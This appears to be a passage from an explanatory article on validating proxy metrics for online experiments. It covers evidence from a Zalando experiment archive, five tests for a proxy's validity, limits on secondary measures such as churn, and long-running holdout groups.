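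In an archive of 262 experiments at the fashion retailer Zalando, with 69 candidate proxies, shared error tended to be larger for the better candidates. In simulations based on the archive, the uncorrected ranking put 82 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 85 per cent after a mild correction that adjusted only for noise in the proxy and 64 per cent after the most aggressive correction. The methods ranked similarly on real experiments that Provenzano had set aside, although none of the individual differences was statistically significant.

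The result may not hold for a company whose changes often raise clicks at the expense of sales. Shared error reflects how strongly two measures are correlated among customers, and extra heartbeats and death were correlated among patients too. The archive of 262 experiments also contained less evidence than its size suggests. A few experiments had such large effects that, for a typical candidate, the archive provided only about as much evidence as ten equally informative experiments. A company with an archive like this can't be confident which candidates rank highest. Chou's analysis suggests that a team with a poor proxy should run fewer, larger experiments so that it can rely more on the goal itself.

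### Five properties and their tests

A good proxy needs a causal route to the goal. To test for one, a team can improve the proxy in several unrelated ways and check whether the goal improves each time. Blood pressure has passed this kind of test with several types of drug. Wedding rings would fail it as a proxy for births, because giving people rings doesn't lead them to have children. The workshop's participants warned that a proxy that works for one kind of change may mislead for another, so a team that has tested its proxy only on changes to notifications shouldn't trust it for changes to ranking.

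Few of a change's effects on the outcome should bypass the proxy. A team can check this by comparing outcomes between people who got the change and people who didn't but have the same proxy value, as Chen did with website visitors. A difference is a reason to distrust the proxy, though it may come from unmeasured differences between people, as in the general health example. Finding no difference is weak evidence for the proxy unless the experiment was large enough to detect a difference that mattered. It also helps to repeat the comparison for new users, heavy users and any other group that might respond differently.

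The proxy must remain valid over the whole range of settings that the optimiser will reach. Past records usually cover only ordinary settings. Before letting the optimiser search freely, a team can try more extreme settings on a small group who have agreed to take part, and measure the goal directly. If that would be dangerous or too slow, the team can confine the optimiser to settings close to those already tested.

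When the target is a pace, the team should test at least one pace that is too slow and one that is too fast, so that the best pace lies inside the tested range. Maya learned 2.1 units an hour at three lessons an hour, 2.5 at five and 2.1 at seven, so a school that tried all three would know that her best pace was between three and seven. The colonoscopy trial that compared six minutes with nine can't locate the best pace, because detection was higher at nine, the slower pace. The school should also test pupils separately, because seven lessons an hour would be far too fast for Tom.

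Finally, the delay before measurement should be long enough to include the reversals likely for that kind of change. A team can estimate this delay by running a few long experiments and recording when effects changed direction or settled. At the rate the workshop reported for daily users of social media, an effect takes about 3.3 months to reach 90 per cent of its final size. Clickbait may need a longer delay, but a change to a button's colour probably doesn't justify waiting even that long.

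### Limits on other measures

Few proxies will pass all five tests, so companies often add limits on secondary measures. A team might reject a change that raises watch time if it also increases complaints or lowers retention. Such limits protect things that the proxy omits. In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, a program that maximised happiness alone ended with a total of 4.25, when the best possible was 6.64. Requiring the program to keep beauty at 2 or above would raise the total to 6, and a minimum of 3 would raise it to 6.58. Whoever sets the limit doesn't need to know exactly how much beauty is worth, but must measure it and choose a sensible minimum.

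Noise makes limits harder to apply. If a team checks 20 unrelated measures and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a harmless change will set off at least one alarm 64 per cent of the time. Demanding stronger evidence of harm reduces false alarms but lets more harmful changes through.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose 2 per cent of users leave a service each week, and the team accepts any change that raises that rate by no more than 0.1 percentage points. After 20 such changes, 4 per cent may be leaving each week, and the average user will stay for 25 weeks instead of 50. A limit on each change doesn't prevent this, so the team should also limit the total loss, measured from a fixed starting point.

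### Long-running comparison groups

A holdout, the group that stays on the original version, provides that starting point. The team can compare the version with all 20 changes to the version with none, which can reveal a rise in the share who leave even if each step was too small to detect. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long-run experiments, and that even a few are very useful.

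The comparison shows the combined effect of the changes but doesn't identify which one caused it. The team may need to withdraw changes one at a time, or keep separate groups for those it considers riskiest. The product also keeps changing during the experiment, so after a year the result may describe a mixture of versions that no longer exists. New users won't be in the group unless the team keeps adding some.

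On a social network, the comparison group isn't fully isolated either, because its members still see posts by people who use the new version. If a new ranking encourages angrier posts, both groups will read more of them, and the difference between the groups will understate the harm. Randomising whole communities reduces this problem but leaves far fewer units to compare.

A comparison group also shows only the effects that the team measures. To find out whether the changes were good for people, the team could periodically ask both groups how they are sleeping, whether they are glad about the time they spend on the service, and whether they would like to spend less.
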